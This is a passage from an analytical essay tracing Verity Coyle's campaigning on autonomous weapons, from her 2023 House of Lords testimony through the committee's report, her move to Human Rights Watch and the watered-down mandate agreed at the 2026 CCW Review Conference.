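The correction brought Coyle back to the campaign's actual position, but it did not address the problem of the pilot. Coyle's best reply was probably that the Phalanx's target profile describes a fast-moving object in the air, not a person. Coyle had come close to saying this when asking for narrow profiles of "military objects".

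But a system that looks for trucks does not have people in its target profile either, and it could kill twenty soldiers at once. The ban on targeting people would not stop it, so the limits on time and area would have to be the main restrictions on its use.

Lord Sarfraz asked whether Coyle could see any way for autonomous weapons to make the world "a safer, better and brighter place" within five years. Coyle said, "No." Coyle then suggested a path for responsible action, citing a joint statement that over 70 states had made at the UN the previous October. Coyle went on to correct the earlier answer about Phalanx and repeated the "no".

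This was too absolute. A gun that shoots down a missile makes a ship's crew safer, and Coyle had just explained why such a gun could stay legal. She might still be right about the overall effect. The committee later concluded that the net effect of these weapons was difficult to determine, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), a summary by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that belongs to Stop Killer Robots.

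### A treaty without the major powers

Hamilton also doubted there was much point in new international law unless China, Russia, the United States and NATO members took part. He asked for evidence that they would, and said nothing had changed since a 2018 Lords report on AI.

Coyle disagreed, having discussed the subject with officials from China, the United States and most NATO countries during several years at the UN talks and seen "a real willingness to work towards regulation". Some of that willingness was only for non-binding guidance, which Coyle said the United States usually preferred. Coyle thought such guidance would be helpful but less than Amnesty wanted.

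Coyle cited the 70-state statement and the Belén communiqué of February 2023 as signs of momentum. In the communiqué, agreed at a meeting in Costa Rica that Coyle attended, Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a legally binding instrument. The UK had been invited but did not attend. The communiqué showed that a whole region would work on the issue outside the CCW, but it was weaker evidence on Hamilton's question, which was about the major military powers.

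Coyle also cited the Arms Trade Treaty as a precedent, having worked on it for "nearly 10 years". Coyle said that Britain did not back that treaty at first but became a strong advocate after committees like this one made recommendations. Coyle added that the United States, Russia and China had all joined the negotiations, even if they "may not have signed up". China had in fact joined the treaty in 2020, so the precedent was stronger than Coyle suggested. Lisvane, who had just said that the technology was moving very fast and regulation very slowly, picked out the words "nearly 10 years".

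Coyle had described productive conversations with the major powers, but then told Baroness Hodgson that Russia was blocking agreement. Hamilton later returned to this apparent contradiction and asked whether everyone had to wait for Russia to lift its veto.

Coyle said no, because the veto existed only in the CCW, and added that Russia's opposition had let other states avoid revealing their own reluctance. That is a believable account of how consensus talks work, but it weakens the earlier claim about willingness, since some governments may have been friendly in meetings because Russia was certain to say no.

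In 2021 Coyle had wanted willing states to negotiate among themselves, but in April 2023 Coyle wanted the discussion to move to the UN in New York, where every member state could take part. This is a better answer to Hamilton, since the major powers would take part without having a veto, though they could still refuse to join any resulting treaty.

Coyle answered the problem of states refusing to join a treaty with the campaign's usual argument about stigma, telling Lord Fairfax that no norm has universal compliance. A military planner might reply that landmines are easier to give up than a technology that could decide a war. Sarfraz shared this worry and asked whether overregulation would let adversaries get ahead. Blanchard could see no military advantage in a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians. That is true for an army that intends to obey the law, but Sarfraz was asking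 about adversaries that might not.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former professional soldier, made the most developed case against new law. He distinguished three things AI could do: inform a decision, make it, or carry it out. When AI only informs or carries out the decision, a person still decides to attack. He argued that even when AI does all three, as in the self-defence of a ship, the person who authorised the system remains legally responsible.

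Houghton also argued that targeting directives, rules of engagement and training already heavily regulate the battlefield. He too wanted to do away with killer robots, but expected existing controls to keep them off the battlefield. He suggested that an outside board could approve systems without proper human involvement if they had a fail-safe record of about 99.9 percent in repeated tests, so that commanders would not have to make that judgement in combat.

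Taddeo accepted that the risks were low in some settings, such as submarine warfare, but said nobody yet had the criteria such a board would need. Test results are only reliable to the extent that the test conditions match those of the war, and Taddeo pointed to the fighting in Ukraine's cities, where far more can go wrong. An officer could be held responsible for a machine they neither understood nor controlled.

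Blanchard thought much of the work would consist of adapting existing rules. One of these is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons for legality. Blanchard explained that this rule falls short because an AI system may change after its review. The US Department of Defense requires another review after a "substantial" change but does not define the word. Passing a review also shows only that a weapon is not inherently unlawful, and its use in a particular place can still be unlawful.

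Coyle did not answer Houghton's question before the chair moved on. Earlier in the session, Coyle had argued that humanitarian law was insufficient because these combinations of technology did not exist when states wrote it. That argument is weak on its own, since general rules against attacking civilians apply to new weapons too. Coyle's argument about policing was better, because Houghton's safeguards are military and Coyle told the committee that weapons developed for armies end up on the streets, as tear gas had.

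### The committee's report and the government's reply

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023, and the government replied on 21 February 2024. The committee agreed with Coyle on several points, and the government agreed with her on fewer.

| Issue | Coyle | Committee | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A process, whether or not it kills | Official definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, the first limited to lethal force | No official definition |
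| Human control | Limits on targets, area and time | Control at every stage, above all in selecting and attacking targets | Meaningful control, through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Prohibitions | Systems that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control | Systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Existing law already prohibits unlawful use |
| International rules | A binding treaty | An "effective international instrument", agreed swiftly | Existing humanitarian law is effective |
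| Forum | The UN in New York | Criticised the UK's reliance on the CCW | The CCW |

The committee's views most closely matched Coyle's on control. It found "context-appropriate" control hard to define, and said the factors that matter include when, where and for how long a system operates. Coyle had complained in 2022 that British policy left out much the same factors.

The committee's position on a treaty matched that of campaigners less closely than they suggested. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the committee's findings, explains that the instrument could be a binding treaty or a set of non-binding measures, although Drone Wars UK described the committee as unequivocally in favour of a treaty. The committee's call also covered only lethal weapons and did not single out those that target people.

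It is unclear how much Coyle contributed to the overlap. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, and its recommendations on definition, control and international rules do not name Coyle or any other witness. Others had been asking for some of the same things for years. The 2018 Lords report had already called for a panel of experts to revise the UK's definition, according to *Lords AI committee*, a response by the campaign group Article 36.

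The government was unusually frank about why it refused to adopt a definition. The Ministry of Defence worried that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which it called a threat to UK defence interests. It feared that such a ban could cover a system capable of acting autonomously even if its operators never let it do so. Coyle's Predator example partly addresses this concern, because the piloted drone falls outside the definition until someone changes how it works.

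Coyle and the ministry had fairly similar views on the Phalanx. The ministry gave high-speed air defence as an example of where more autonomy might be appropriate than in a crowded city, which is close to Coyle's corrected answer. They disagreed about whether a new treaty should set the limits on autonomy or the ministry should decide them case by case under existing law.

Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records that Houghton, who had helped write the report, declared advisory roles in the defence industry and asked the minister not to let "undue caution" hold back progress. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee and co-chaired the group that heard Coyle in 2022, asked whether the government would support a binding instrument by 2026.

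## Human Rights Watch and the 2026 Review Conference

Coyle still worked for Amnesty on 12 May 2025, when the UN General Assembly opened its first meeting on autonomous weapons in New York. Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'* quotes Coyle, misspelled as "Verity Cole", warning the meeting that "the reality of autonomous weapons systems on the battlefield is increasing". Two years earlier, Coyle had told the House of Lords that no deployed weapon yet combined sensing, matching and the use of force. The New York speech is Coyle's latest dated statement for Amnesty.

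Human Rights Watch listed Coyle as a deputy director by June 2026, so the move happened in the thirteen months before that. It may have come late in that period, because the organisation's spokesperson in *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), from December 2025, was Mark Hiznay, an associate director, although landmines are now part of Coyle's portfolio. This is weak evidence, since large organisations have more than one spokesperson on a subject.

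Mary Wareham previously held a post very similar to Coyle's. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she was deputy director of the same division and managed its arms programme, after coordinating the Stop Killer Robots coalition. By January 2026 the organisation listed her as a former deputy director. Coyle may have succeeded her, but neither person's profile mentions a succession.

Coyle now oversees work on landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas and autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's profile of Coyle calls this field "humanitarian disarmament", meaning efforts to restrict weapons because of what they do to people, and says much of the work happens through global coalitions. The list does not include the arms trade or policing equipment, which took up most of Coyle's earlier career.

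### Cluster munitions and the argument from stigma

Coyle's clearest public statement in the new post concerns cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. In Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure*, published on 8 September 2026, Coyle urged countries to renew their commitment to the 2008 treaty banning the weapons. Coyle said the clearest way to do so was for every member to condemn their continued production, stockpiling and transfer.

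According to figures released that day, cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status was known. Lithuania had become the first country to leave the treaty, and the United States and Türkiye had disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

This matters for autonomous weapons because Coyle had held up the cluster munitions treaty in 2021 as a model of what willing states could do without the major powers. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the treaty since 2008. But Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand, none of which belongs to the treaty, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. States that expect to need a weapon are also less likely to join a ban on it, so the members' restraint cannot be credited entirely to the treaty.

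The landmine treaty is also losing support. SIPRI reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing security concerns related to the war in Ukraine. These countries had accepted the norm and changed their minds when they felt threatened, which is a harder case for campaigners than a country that never joined.

### The General Assembly takes up the subject

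In April 2023 Coyle had asked for the discussion to move from the CCW to the UN in New York, where no state has a veto. Part of the discussion soon moved there. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Common Dreams gives the number in favour as 164, the count from an earlier committee vote. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up the consultations at which Coyle spoke in May 2025.

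Officials from 96 countries, about half the UN's membership, attended the two-day meeting, according to Human Rights Watch. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, reports that the organisers also admitted campaigners, scientists and the weapons industry, and that the discussion went beyond the law of armed conflict to human rights, ethics and security. The broader scope suited Amnesty, which had complained since 2015 that the CCW doesn't cover policing. Stop Killer Robots reports that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both spoke at the meeting.

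These were informal consultations, and nobody had a mandate to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding instrument by 2026, and the best chance of at least starting negotiations that year was back in Geneva, at the CCW's next Review Conference. Human Rights Watch therefore lobbied hard in the forum that Coyle had wanted states to leave. This was sensible because a CCW mandate would have brought Russia and the United States into the negotiations.

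Human Rights Watch has also supported both routes for incendiary weapons. In a joint report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it recommended that states discuss these weapons at the 2026 Review Conference and in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which does not need consensus.

### The expert group's text

A group of government experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument for the CCW. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) described their draft as a good basis for negotiations but "not an end in itself".

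The group held its final session at the turn of September. Bonnie Docherty spoke there for Human Rights Watch, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the speech in full. Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or make it stronger, and above all to keep paragraph 36, on human judgement and control. Its main components were:

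- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the type of target, area, duration, scale and number of engagements
- assurances that only a person can change the targets or the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system

This is close to what Coyle had asked the British Parliament to support. Under these provisions, a commander who sends out a drone to find tanks might confine it to a particular valley for two hours and allow it three strikes. The drone could not start attacking trucks on its own.

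The last component is the most difficult for armies, because autonomy is most useful when the enemy has jammed a drone's radio link, and a commander cannot then call the drone off. A timer that shuts the drone down would help, but only once it ran out.

The draft also lacked a prohibition on systems that target people and an explicit reference to human rights law, both of which campaigners wanted. Docherty asked for both but said these changes "can wait for negotiations". Human Rights Watch was willing to accept a text without one of the campaign's central demands if that would start negotiations on a treaty.

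The governments weakened the draft before they adopted it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the final report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made, but judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them CCW members. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, was more critical, calling the report "heavily watered-down". Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that, like Human Rights Watch, wants a treaty.

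### The week in Geneva

Campaigners and their allies went into the Review Conference with support from more governments than in 2021. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a report in *The Guardian*, the Irish-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A protocol is a separate treaty attached to the CCW, which already has five, each on a particular kind of weapon.

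Rights groups made a last appeal on 12 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". An Amnesty programme director, quoted in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), said autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and called for meaningful constraints now.

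The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported, and Russia blocked the agenda. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted supporters again, and its update was headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were among the CCW's 128 members, they made up about three-quarters of the total, compared with just over half in 2021.

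It made little difference. Løvold followed the wording of the proposed mandate as it shrank over the last few days:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
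| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The early proposal had the support of a clear majority. On Friday afternoon, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) was already blaming Russia for the delay. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia then objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed in the last hours.

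Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold describes American and Russian delegates gradually weakening the text together, but the detailed account of the final night concerns Russian objections, so it is hard to tell whether the United States would have blocked a mandate on its own. Coyle told the Lords in 2023 that Russia's opposition let other governments avoid revealing their own reluctance, and the same may have happened here.

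The agreed text gives states until 2028 to work on the instrument. It does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding, and adopting it later as a protocol would again require consensus.

### The case against a new treaty

According to Bot Mutiny, the United States holds that each state should impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons. The British government did not back the Irish-led statement, and had told Parliament in 2024 that existing law was effective.

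There is a reasonable argument for this. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, whatever software it runs, so a treaty that repeats this rule would add little. One that goes further might deprive law-abiding armies of useful weapons while their enemies ignored it, and inspectors would struggle to detect violations. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty also suggest that governments may abandon such promises when they feel threatened.

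The argument is weaker on the details of human control. Existing law requires attackers to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, but it sets no limit on how long a machine may search for targets without supervision or how large an area it may cover. If each government sets its own limits, it can also loosen them in secret, and its rivals will assume that it has. Shared limits might be worth having even if states could only partly verify them.

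Under the consensus rule, opponents could have joined negotiations and still blocked the result, so it is not obvious why they resisted the word "negotiate" so strongly. A likely reason is that negotiations would have produced a draft treaty, which other states could then have taken to another forum.

### Reactions to the outcome

Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the decision pushed the problem "down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks. Neither this report nor Løvold's quotes Coyle.

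Officials were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. In a statement that Ziegler reproduces, the Swiss foreign ministry said states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons and called this a significant step forward. A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had some reason to present it as a success.

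The campaigners' reading is closer to the truth. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2021 one because its goal is an instrument rather than just "possible measures". But the experts had already spent three years drafting elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to spend two more on the instrument itself, under the same rule that let Russia remove "prohibitions and restrictions" from the instrument's description.

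Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue would now have to pursue it elsewhere. The obvious options are the two Coyle had suggested, a treaty among willing states or a process in the General Assembly. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but by then its supporters had a finished text that only three states had blocked. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have large majorities and an expert report, but they would still have to negotiate the text.
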